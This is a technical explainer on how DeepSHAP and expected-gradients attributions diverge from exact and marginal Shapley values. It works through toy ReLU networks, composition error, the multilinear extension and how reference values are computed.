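# How far DeepSHAP and gradient estimators diverge from exact and sampled Shapley values

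## What do DeepSHAP, expected gradients and the Shapley value each compute?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and weight, and returns a number. An attribution method splits that number into shares, one per feature, so that a doctor or an engineer can see which features raised the prediction and which lowered it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions. Each method needs a way to represent an absent feature, or a point of comparison for the prediction, and different choices give different shares.

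One of the best-known rules for making the split is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most neural networks, so practitioners use faster substitutes. Two common substitutes are DeepSHAP and expected gradients (also called GradientSHAP). Both carry the SHAP name, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and return numbers that look like Shapley values but can differ from them.

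### One small prediction

Suppose a model uses three yes-or-no features to predict how many days late a parcel will arrive. A storm adds three days, a public holiday adds two, and express shipping subtracts one. The schedule also has one day of slack, and a parcel never counts as less than zero days late. The predicted delay is therefore max(0, h), where h = 3·storm + 2·holiday − express − 1. This is about the smallest possible neural network, with one linear layer followed by one ReLU, the function max(0, h) that many networks use as their nonlinearity.

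For a parcel sent by express on a holiday during a storm, h is 3 and the predicted delay is three days. The weights 3, 2 and −1 add up to four days, one day more than the predicted delay, because the slack absorbed a day. The question is how much of the delay to attribute to the storm.

The Shapley calculation starts from an ordinary parcel (no storm, no holiday, standard shipping, zero delay), changes its features one at a time to those of the parcel being explained, and measures how much the prediction moves at each step. A feature's effect depends on the order, so the calculation averages it over all orders.

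| Order | Storm | Holiday | Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm, holiday, express | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| storm, express, holiday | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| holiday, storm, express | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| holiday, express, storm | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| express, storm, holiday | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| express, holiday, storm | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2.33** | **1.33** | **−0.67** |

A storm that comes first causes two days of delay because the slack absorbs the third, but a storm that comes after a holiday causes three because the holiday has already used up the slack.

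The general definition needs two terms. A *baseline* is a single input whose values stand in for absent features; here it is the ordinary parcel. A *coalition* S is a subset of the features that keep their actual values while the rest take the baseline's. Write v(S) for the model's output on that mixed input, and d for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

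where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the formula with a company: v(S) is the profit on a day when the employees in S turn up, and the last bracket is the extra profit that employee i brings to that group.

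In every row of the table, the three contributions add up to 3 because together they account for the change from the baseline's output to the actual output. Their averages must therefore also add up to 3. This is *completeness*, the property that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, calls it local accuracy and combines it with two other conditions. A missing feature must get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present. The paper shows that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions, which is the main reason to treat it as the target. Completeness alone is a much weaker requirement. DeepSHAP meets it exactly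 and expected gradients meets it in the limit, so a correct sum is no evidence that the individual attributions are right.

### From one baseline to a background set

The choice of baseline is often arbitrary, but it affects the attributions. Chen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with an all-zeros baseline. Recoding gender so that men are 1 instead of 0 changes a man's gender attribution from 0 to −10, although the two models are equivalent.

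The usual remedy is to average over a *background set*, which is a sample of baselines. With a single baseline b, the Shapley value of the game above is the *baseline Shapley value*. With a background set B, v(S) becomes the average output when the absent features take their values from each member of B in turn, and the Shapley value of this new game is the *marginal Shapley value*, sometimes called interventional. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls these Baseline Shapley and Random Baseline Shapley, where the second is the expected value of the first over random baselines.

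The link between them is simple. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v with fixed weights, so it makes no difference whether one averages v over the baselines first and then applies the formula, or applies the formula to each baseline and then averages the results:

φᵢ(x, B) = (1/|B|) Σ φᵢ(x, b), summed over the baselines b in B.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) prove this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* to justify DeepSHAP's averaging step. In the parcel example, a second baseline could be a parcel sent by standard shipping on a holiday without a storm, with a predicted delay of one day. Relative to this baseline, the storm gets 3, the holiday gets 0 because both parcels share it, and express shipping gets −1. Averaging the two sets of baseline Shapley values gives 2.67 for the storm, 0.67 for the holiday and −0.83 for express shipping. These sum to 2.5,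 the prediction of 3 minus the background set's average output of 0.5, so completeness holds relative to that average.

The conditional Shapley value, also called SHAP, draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones. Lundberg and Lee started from this definition, then simplified it by assuming independent features. Conditional and marginal values can differ sharply. Chen and colleagues (2022) describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index, yet conditional Shapley values gave the index high importance because it correlates with features the model did use. DeepSHAP and expected gradients both substitute whole baselines without regard to such correlations, so they should be scored against the marginal value. Scoring them against conditional values would mix approximation error with a difference of definition.

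### Why not compute it exactly?

Every coalition needs its own run of the model, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, and thirty give more than a billion. One of the networks that Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained in 2019 predicts 15-year mortality from 79 features, which gives about 6 × 10²³ coalitions for each of their 1,000 baselines.

Chen and colleagues (2022) list fast algorithms that use a model's structure to compute exact Shapley values. The list covers linear models and decision trees, but neural networks only when their architecture is heavily restricted. For any model, Shapley values can instead be estimated by sampling coalitions at random. The estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows, but sampling is slow for a large network.

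### DeepSHAP: two activations and a ratio

A simple, fast way to estimate attributions is to multiply the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature, by the change in that feature. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for all features at once. For the express parcel, this method gives 3, 2 and −1, which sum to 4 instead of 3. It can also miss a contribution entirely. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each, although together they produced the whole output.

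DeepLIFT replaces slopes with differences from a baseline, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over a background set of baselines.

1. Run the network forward on x and store the activation of every neuron. Do the same for a baseline b. Each neuron now has a difference Δ between its two activations.
2. Give every operation a multiplier. For a linear layer it is the ordinary weight. For a nonlinearity such as a ReLU the *Rescale rule* sets it to the change in output over the change in input, Δoutput/Δinput. Where Δinput is close to zero, the gradient takes its place, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.
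3. Work backwards from the output. The multiplier from a feature to the output is the sum, over all neurons in between, of the multiplier into the neuron times the multiplier out of it.
4. Multiply each feature's final multiplier by xᵢ − bᵢ.
5. Repeat for every baseline in the background set and average.

The chaining in step 3 has the same form as the chain rule for gradients. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use this to show that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with the derivative at each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio Δoutput/Δinput. A single backward pass per baseline is therefore enough.

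For the parcel and the ordinary-day baseline, h moves from −1 to 3 and the output from 0 to 3, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.75. The storm gets an attribution of 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, the holiday 1.5 and express −0.75. Against the holiday baseline, h and the output both move from 1 to 3, so the multiplier is 1 and the attributions are 3, 0 and −1, which are exactly the Shapley values for that baseline. Averaged over the two baselines, the attributions are 2.625, 0.75 and −0.875, compared with exact marginal Shapley values of 2.667, 0.667 and −0.833.

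The sum is 2.5 in both cases. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove by induction that completeness holds at every layer under this kind of propagation, and that the result equals the Shapley value when every layer is linear. Equality with the Shapley value does not hold in general when the chain includes a nonlinearity, because the rule treats the ReLU and the sum that feeds it as two separate functions.

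### How DeepSHAP's baseline changed

The 2017 version of DeepSHAP omitted step 5. Lundberg and Lee interpreted DeepLIFT's reference input as the expected value of the features, E[x], and ran the method once against that average. They stated that this interpretation assumes independent features and a linear model. For a linear model, the output at the average input equals the average of the outputs, so one baseline can replace many.

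Neural networks are not linear, so the prediction for an average baseline can differ from the average prediction over the baselines. In the parcel example, the average of the two baselines is a parcel sent on half a holiday. For that parcel, h and the predicted delay are both exactly 0, whereas the average predicted delay of the two real baselines is 0.5. DeepLIFT run against the average baseline gives 3, 1 and −1. These sum to 3, the difference from the half-holiday parcel's prediction, instead of 2.5, the difference from the average prediction. Even an exact Shapley computation against the half-holiday parcel would have the same total.

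In 2019, Chen, Lundberg and Lee identified this problem in the original formulation. Instead of using the average input as the baseline, they computed attributions for each of several baselines and averaged them. Their 2021 paper repeats the point and names linear models as the only exception. Shrikumar and colleagues had already averaged over several baselines for DNA sequences, using shuffled copies of each sequence. The 2019 paper added the argument that the average of the attributions, not the attribution computed against the average input, corresponds to the marginal Shapley value.

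Both papers by Chen, Lundberg and Lee also compare a background set with the other common shortcut, a single all-black image. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and explained its predictions for pictures of dark objects such as a plane, a horse and an ostrich. With the black baseline, dark pixels received almost no attribution, because step 4 returns zero where xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. With 1,000 random training images as the background set, the same pixels received substantial attributions. The background set also determines which comparison the attributions describe. In the 2021 paper, the explanation of one 74-year-old man's predicted mortality put heavy weight on age and sex when the background set came from the general population. With a background set of men over 60, the effect of sex vanished, age counted for less, and physical activity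 counted for much more. Both explanations are correct for their own comparisons, so an approximation error is meaningful only when the estimate and the reference value use the same background set.

### Expected gradients: random points on a line

Expected gradients starts from a different repair of the plain gradient. Instead of replacing slopes by ratios inside the network, it averages the slope of the whole network along the way from baseline to input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the single-baseline version integrated gradients:

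IGᵢ(x, b) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b), with α running from 0 to 1.

Completeness follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the straight line. The original recommendation is to compute the integral with 20 to 300 gradients, and a background set requires that many for each baseline.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid the multiplication by sampling baselines and points along the line together, which works because both averages are expectations. Each draw takes a random baseline b from the data and a random number α between 0 and 1. The method computes the network's gradient with respect to feature i at the point b + α(x − b), multiplies it by xᵢ − bᵢ, and averages these products over many draws. As the number of draws grows, the average converges to integrated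 gradients averaged over the whole distribution of baselines.

For the parcel, drawing the ordinary-day baseline with α = 0.1 gives h = −0.6. The ReLU is off there, so the gradient is zero and the draw contributes 0 to all three features. With the same baseline and α = 0.6, h = 1.4 and the draw contributes 3, 2 and −1. A draw of the holiday baseline contributes 3, 0 and −1 for any α. Over many draws, the averages converge to 2.625, 0.75 and −0.875.

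These numbers match DeepSHAP's because, when a single ReLU acts on a linear sum, the average slope along the line equals the change in output divided by the change in input. In a network with several layers, the two methods can give different values.

Expected gradients converges to an average of integrated gradients over baselines. Sundararajan and Najmi describe integrated gradients as an analogue of the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing method, which brings all features in gradually and at the same rate. The Shapley value instead switches each feature on all at once and averages over every possible order.

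Some implementations also add Gaussian noise to the input before taking the gradient, as Cedro and Chlebus (2026) describe for GradientSHAP on image models in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. The sampled points then no longer lie on the line from baseline to input, so the average can converge to a slightly different value, and completeness can be only approximate however many samples are used. GradientSHAP results are therefore comparable only if their noise settings match.

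### Bias, variance and the number of passes

An estimate of a Shapley value can have two kinds of error, bias and variance. *Bias* is the difference between the long-run average of the estimate and the true value, and using more samples does not reduce it. *Variance* is the random error around that average, which shrinks as the estimator uses more samples.

The parcel separates them neatly. A single draw of expected gradients gives the storm either 3 (seven times in eight) or 0. The standard deviation of one draw is therefore about 0.99. With 200 draws the random error is typically about 0.07, and with 20,000 draws about 0.007. But the average those draws approach is 2.625, and the marginal Shapley value is 2.667. The gap of 0.04 is bias, and no number of draws removes it. At 200 draws the noise hides it. (Nothing about the size of the gap on real networks follows from a toy with one ReLU.)

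DeepSHAP has the same bias here but no sampling noise. It is deterministic for a fixed background set, so Chen and colleagues (2022) list it as biased but variance-free. A new random background set would change its output, but it would also change the marginal Shapley value for that set. Expected gradients gives slightly different numbers on each run, and its attributions add up exactly only in the limit of many draws. Single draws for the parcel sum to 0, 2 or 4, while the correct total is 2.5.

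The attraction of both methods is that they need little compute. The table below gives the number of passes needed to explain one input, with B baselines, d features, k steps along the line for integrated gradients and n draws for expected gradients. The last column uses d = 79, B = 1,000 and n = 1,000.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal Shapley value | B × 2ᵈ | none | about 6 × 10²⁶ forward |
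| Integrated gradients, averaged over the background set | B × k | B × k | 20,000 to 300,000 of each |
| DeepSHAP | B + 1 | B | 1,001 forward, 1,000 backward |
| Expected gradients | n | n | 1,000 of each |

Only the exact method's computing time depends on the number of features. DeepSHAP's time depends on the size of the background set. For expected gradients, the user chooses the number of draws, n, and more draws take longer but reduce noise. Erion and colleagues use 100 draws for the attribution maps in their paper. When they build the attributions into a network's training, they use only one draw per example at each step, which is enough because the noise averages out over many steps.

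*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a paper on explaining vision models, still gives the usual reason for choosing DeepLIFT over integrated gradients, which is that DeepLIFT uses a single-point estimate instead of repeated backpropagation. DeepSHAP can also be much faster than sampling. When Chen and colleagues (2021) explained an image network that feeds a tree model, DeepSHAP ran about ten times faster than general-purpose methods set to 100,000 samples each.

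## Why can the fast methods miss the Shapley value even with unlimited samples?

In the parcel example, both fast methods had a bias of about 0.04 days in the storm's share, but for different reasons. DeepSHAP works out shares for one operation at a time and multiplies them together, which doesn't generally give the Shapley values of the whole network. Expected gradients treats the network as a whole, but its average converges to the solution of a different sharing problem. Neither problem arises when the model is linear.

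### Linear models

In the linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, switching feature i from its baseline value bᵢ to its actual value xᵢ changes the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), whichever other features are already present. The change is the same in every order, so the Shapley value is also βᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Integrated gradients gives the same value because it multiplies xᵢ − bᵢ by the average slope, and the slope is βᵢ everywhere.

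When every layer is linear, DeepSHAP's chained multipliers also add up to βᵢ, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear equation. Chen and colleagues started from this argument in their 2019 account of DeepSHAP.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) proves the agreement for a baseline of zeros. The proof also covers two cruder methods, multiplying the gradient by the input and occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records how much the output falls. With a background set, the common answer is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average over the set.

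### One subtraction and one ReLU

The agreement can fail even in a network with a single ReLU. Let network A compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1). Its outputs on the four coalitions are 0 with neither feature, 3 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone (the ReLU turns −1 into 0) and 2 with both. If x₁ enters first, it adds 3 and x₂ then subtracts 1. If x₂ enters first, it adds 0 and x₁ then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 2.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

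DeepSHAP attributes 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The weighted sum x₁ − x₂ and the ReLU's output both rise from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 1. Integrated gradients gives the same values. The sum is never negative on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the slopes there are always 1 and −1.

Taken alone, each step of the DeepSHAP calculation is a correct Shapley calculation. The subtraction is linear, so 3 and −1 are the exact shares of the change in the sum. The ReLU has only one input, and a single player gets the whole payoff, so assigning the full change of 2 to the sum is also exact. The error arises when DeepSHAP multiplies the two results. *Composition error* is the bias that comes from explaining parts of a network separately and chaining the results. In 2019, Chen and colleagues described the Rescale rule as an exact attribution for the nonlinearity that the rule then passes back linearly,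 an approximation they accepted in return for speed and completeness. Ancona and colleagues state more generally that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values.

Derivatives do obey a chain rule, because smooth functions are nearly linear over very small changes. The Shapley value describes large changes and uses the model's output for every coalition. The ReLU in network A receives 0, 3, −1 and 2 across the four coalitions, but the Rescale rule uses only the 0 and the 2.

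Deleting the ReLU from network A leaves x₁ − x₂, which has the same sums and outputs as network A at both the baseline and the input. DeepSHAP therefore returns 3 and −1 again, which are now the correct Shapley values. Any rule that uses only a nonlinearity's values at those two points must return the same shares with and without the ReLU, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two networks. A larger background set does not fix this. It adds more pairs of runs, each with its own error, and those errors may partly cancel, but they don't always.

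For positive inputs, DeepSHAP's error on each feature of network A is half the smaller of x₁ and x₂. Relative to the output, this error is largest where the two inputs nearly cancel. With x₂ fixed at 1 and x₁ at 1.01, DeepSHAP attributes 1.01 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. When x₁ falls to 0.99, the output and the multiplier become 0, and so do both attributions. The Shapley values barely change, from 0.51 and −0.5 to 0.495 and −0.495. Integrated gradients jumps in the same way as DeepSHAP. Ancona and colleagues list continuity among the properties an attribution method should have, meaning that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical attributions. The jump occurs only if the weighted sum is exactly zero at the baseline, as in a unit with no bias term and an all-zeros baseline. If the sum is only close to zero there, the attributions change steeply instead of jumping.

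### Is DeepSHAP exact for ReLU layers with one baseline?

In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey state that DeepSHAP is exact for linear models and for compositions of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline, and call it a heuristic only for more complex architectures. Network A is a counterexample to the claim about ReLU layers. It has one linear layer, one ReLU and one fixed baseline, but DeepSHAP gives 3 and −1 where the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5.

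Measurements published in 2019 had already shown that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can miss the exact Shapley values. Chen and colleagues tested the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100) with an all-zeros baseline. They drew 100 inputs from a discrete uniform distribution between −1,000 and 1,000 and computed the exact Shapley values for each. A modified version of DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, came much closer to the exact values than the Rescale rule did.

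The statement becomes true if we also require that no ReLU switches on or off across the mixtures of the input and the baseline. The network is then linear on every coalition, and the argument for linear models applies. This is why DeepSHAP's shares for the parcel were exact against the holiday baseline. The sum h takes the values 1, 4, 0 and 3 over the mixtures of that baseline and the parcel, so it is never negative. Against the ordinary-day baseline, h is negative for some mixtures and positive for others, and the shares are wrong.

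The mistake may have come from a related, correct result that DeepSHAP and integrated gradients always give the same attributions for a single ReLU acting on a weighted sum. Those attributions can still differ from the Shapley values, as they do on network A.

### The same function with different wiring

The Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs, so two networks that always produce the same output must have the same Shapley values. DeepSHAP also depends on the activations inside the network. Consider these two:

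- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).
- Network C computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks compute the same function and differ only in where they subtract the 1. When x₁ is at least 1, both reduce to ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). When x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives zero or a negative number in both networks, so the output is 0.

For the same baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), both networks output 0 with neither feature, 2 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 1 with both, so the Shapley values are 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. Integrated gradients also gives these values for both networks, because the output stays at 0 for the first half of the line from baseline to input and then has slope 1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂.

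In network B, DeepSHAP assigns each inner ReLU a multiplier of 1. The outer ReLU's input moves from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The shares are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5, which are the correct Shapley values.

In network C, the input of the ReLU on x₁ − 1 rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is ⅔. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The share of x₁ is 3 × ⅔ = 2, and the share of x₂ is −1.

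| Network | Output | Shapley value | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2 | 2.5, −0.5 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| C: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) | 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |

DeepSHAP gets network C wrong because network C contains network A. The outer ReLU receives the values 2 and 1 and subtracts one from the other, so DeepSHAP makes the same error of 0.5 there. On network B with x₁ = 3, DeepSHAP matches the Shapley values only when x₂ is exactly 1 or contributes nothing. At the input (3, 0.5), DeepSHAP gives 1.8 and −0.3, while the Shapley values are 1.75 and −0.25.

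DeepSHAP lacks *implementation invariance* here, which requires the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients, showed in 2017 that DeepLIFT violates this property. Integrated gradients satisfies it because a gradient depends only on the function. One table in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, but another table and the appendix list the property as conditional. Networks B and C show that "conditional" is correct.

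Chen and colleagues conceded in 2021 that DeepSHAP does not guarantee this property. They consider DeepSHAP suitable for debugging and for finding leads for closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with stronger guarantees to completion or using an interpretable model instead.

Subtracting network C from network B gives a network that outputs 0 for every input, so both Shapley values are 0. DeepSHAP adds attributions across parallel branches, so it assigns 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 to x₁ and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 to x₂. Adding this zero network to a linear model would leave every prediction unchanged but shift DeepSHAP's attributions. DeepSHAP's exactness on linear models therefore depends on every layer being linear, not just the overall input-output relationship.

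### Why the sum comes out right every time

DeepSHAP's shares add up to the correct total in every row of the table, and to 0 for the zero network. This is because, at each unit, the Rescale rule divides the credit from the layer above among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions to the change in the weighted sum. These proportions add up to 1, so no credit is gained or lost between layers. The total would still be correct if the proportions were wrong, for example if the rule gave all of a unit's credit to its first changed input.

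In network C, each share is wrong by 0.5, half of the whole output, but the two errors cancel in the sum. A correct total therefore doesn't confirm that the shares are correct, although a wrong total proves that something went wrong, such as the software mishandling an operation.

DeepSHAP satisfies completeness exactly, as Chen and colleagues proved in 2021, but the shares it assigns to individual features are approximate. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly mark its completeness as conditional in their comparison table, and their appendix says completeness is approximate because the method makes only one forward and one backward pass.

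### Exact shares at every unit are not enough

One repair is to treat each weighted sum and its nonlinearity as one function and compute better shares for it. In 2021 Chen and colleagues described a family of rules that do this. Each rule splits a unit's inputs into K groups, computes each group's exact Shapley value for this combined function, and divides that value among the group's members in proportion to their contributions to the sum. The Rescale rule is the case K = 1, and RevealCancel is the case K = 2, with one group for the inputs that push the sum up and another for those that push it down. The amount of computation grows exponentially with K.

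RevealCancel gives the right answer for network A because each group contains a single feature, so the rule performs the full Shapley calculation. It is not always more accurate than the Rescale rule, however. For the parcel and the ordinary-day baseline, the storm and the holiday form one group and express shipping forms the other. RevealCancel gives 3.5 days to the first group and −0.5 to express shipping, then splits the 3.5 in the ratio 3 to 2, which gives the storm 2.1 and the holiday 1.4. The exact values for the storm, the holiday and express shipping are 2.33, 1.33 and −0.67. The Rescale rule gives 2.25, 1.5 and −0.75, which are closer on average.

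Even a rule that gives exact Shapley values at every unit can be wrong once those values are chained across layers, which is called composition error. The network ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1) computes the same function as networks B and C for non-negative inputs, so its Shapley values at (3, 1) are again 1.5 and −0.5. The inner unit is network A, with exact shares of 2.5 and −0.5 in an output of 2. The outer unit turns that 2 into a final output of 1, and its only input gets all the credit. Chaining the two exact explanations therefore halves the inner shares to 1.25 and −0.25, which are both wrong. The cruder Rescale rule happens to give the correct values on this wiring.

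*Shapley Explanation Networks*, or ShapNets, give each hidden unit only two to four inputs, so a program can compute exact Shapley values at each unit by enumerating every coalition of its inputs. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues reports that the resulting attributions are exact for shallow ShapNets, which have a single hidden layer. They are biased for deep ShapNets because the method still works layer by layer.

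The problem extends beyond neural networks. In 2021, Chen and colleagues applied the same chaining to a simulated lending pipeline, in which a fraud-score model and a credit-score model feed a bank's model. Two of the three models are tree ensembles, for which exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. However, chaining exact explanations of the separate models still does not produce an exact explanation of the pipeline. The chaining does let each company keep its model private.

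### What expected gradients converges to

Expected gradients avoids composition error because it uses only the gradient of the whole network, and gradients obey the chain rule. With unlimited samples, it converges to integrated gradients averaged over the background set. For a single baseline, integrated gradients is the *Aumann–Shapley value*, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed in a 1974 book for games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect on the outcome. Sarpong and Commey give the Aumann–Shapley formula for a differentiable function, which is identical to the integrated gradients formula.

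Cutting the features into slices shows how this value relates to the ordinary Shapley value. Take f = x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). If each whole feature is a player, the output is 0 until both are present, then 1. Each feature is added last in half of the orders, so both Shapley values are ½.

Now suppose each feature rises from 0 to 1 in two steps of ½, and the four steps are treated as four players in random order. Averaged over the six equally likely patterns of steps, the two steps of x₁ account for 7/12 of the output, or about 0.583. With m steps per feature, the share of x₁ is 2/3 − 1/(6m), which is ½ for m = 1 and approaches 2/3 as the steps get smaller.

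With very many thin slices, a random order raises the features almost in step, so nearly all the mixtures lie close to the straight line along which integrated gradients measures the slope. Integrated gradients therefore gives the limit directly. On that line, which runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α. The slope with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages 2/3 over α from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁² = α², which averages 1/3.

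Whether this is a reasonable way to divide a prediction depends on the features. Ancona and colleagues grant that integrated gradients has better theoretical properties than layer-by-layer methods, but doubt that a theory in which each player has a negligible effect suits a model with a limited number of features, any one of which may have a large effect.

When features can only be 0 or 1, integrated gradients can miss the Shapley value because it depends on the model's slopes at values in between. For example, the functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ are identical on every input that can occur, so their Shapley values are identical too. But integrated gradients gives ½ and ½ for x₁x₂ and 2/3 and 1/3 for x₁²x₂. The training data contains no values between 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine the slopes there.

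The Aumann–Shapley value is a legitimate attribution in its own right, and expected gradients estimates it without bias. The bias appears when a user reads the result as a Shapley value, because the two values are equal only under certain conditions. The survey by Sarpong and Commey describes GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value under the data distribution, but the formula it gives is for the expected Aumann–Shapley value.

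### When the two values coincide

The Shapley value can also be written as an average slope along the straight line from baseline to input, but for a different function. The construction is the *multilinear extension*, due to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Suppose that feature i is present with probability zᵢ, independently of the others, and let G(z) be the average of v over the random coalitions that result:

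G(z) = Σ v(S) × (product of zᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − zⱼ for j not in S), summed over all coalitions S.

G is *multilinear*, which means that it is linear in each zᵢ when the others are fixed. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the resulting formula for the Shapley value, which in this notation is

φᵢ = ∫ ∂G/∂zᵢ at the point (α, …, α), with α running from 0 to 1.

If each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, all arrival orders are equally likely, so a feature's average contribution on arrival is its Shapley value. When feature i arrives at time α, each other feature has already arrived with probability α, so i's average contribution is the slope of G with respect to zᵢ at (α, …, α). Averaging this slope over α gives the integral.

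Integrated gradients has the same form. Let g(z) be the model's output when each feature has moved a fraction zᵢ of the way from its baseline value to its actual value. Then

IGᵢ = ∫ ∂g/∂zᵢ at the point (α, …, α), with α running from 0 to 1.

The functions g and G agree at the corners, where every zᵢ is 0 or 1, because both equal the model's output on a coalition there. They may differ elsewhere. A multilinear function is determined by its values at the corners, so if g is itself multilinear, then g and G are the same function, and integrated gradients equals the Shapley value.

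The product x₁x₂ meets this condition. Both methods give each input ½ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, an example Sarpong and Commey also work through. The function x₁²x₂ does not meet it. It has the same coalition outputs as x₁x₂, so G(z) = z₁z₂, but g(z) = z₁²z₂. Halfway along the line, G is ¼ and g is ⅛.

The two methods agree on every multilinear function and on some others. If a term depends on only one feature, both methods assign all of its change to that feature, however curved the term is. Both also handle the terms of a sum separately, so they agree on any function made of single-feature terms plus products of different features, which includes every quadratic function. If a whole model has this form, the methods agree for every baseline, so expected gradients converges to the marginal Shapley value. Among polynomials, disagreement starts at the third degree, with terms like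 x₁²x₂.

For ReLU networks, the condition covers little beyond the linear case. These networks are piecewise linear and contain no products of features, so g is multilinear only if the network is linear over the whole box of mixtures between baseline and input. In network A, g(z) = ReLU(3z₁ − z₂) and G(z) = 3z₁ − z₁z₂. The slopes of G along the line are 3 − α and −α, which average to the Shapley values of 2.5 and −0.5. The slopes of g are 3 and −1 along the whole line, so integrated gradients gives 3 and −1. The line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) stays where the ReLU is on, so integrated gradients uses no information from the corner (0, 1), where only x₂ is present and the ReLU is off.

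Neither fast method is always closer to the Shapley values. On network C, integrated gradients is exact and DeepSHAP is wrong, but the ranking reverses for ReLU(3·ReLU(x₁ − 2) − 1 − x₂) at the same input and baseline. The coalition outputs are again 0, 2, 0 and 1, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, and DeepSHAP reproduces them. On the straight line from baseline to input, the output stays at 0 until α reaches 7/8. The slopes are 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂ over the last eighth of the line and 0 before that, so integrated gradients gives 1.125 to x₁ and −0.125 to x₂.

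## Where does the reference value come from, and how accurate is it?

The toy networks so far had two or three features, so we could calculate their Shapley values in a few lines of arithmetic. Measuring the same biases on a trained network requires a *reference value*, a Shapley value accurate enough to compare the fast estimate against. A noisy reference adds error to the comparison, and a reference computed for a slightly different problem can make a correct estimate look wrong.

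### Exact enumeration

The safest method is to run the model on every coalition and apply the Shapley formula. A model with 18 features has 262,144 coalitions, so using a background set of 100 baselines takes about 26 million model evaluations for one input. The only remaining uncertainty is whether those 100 baselines represent the data well.

The SHAP library's documentation recommends enumerating coalitions when fewer than about 15 features differ from the background. According to its notebook *Exact explainer*, the library orders the coalitions so that few inputs change from one to the next, which can save some model runs.

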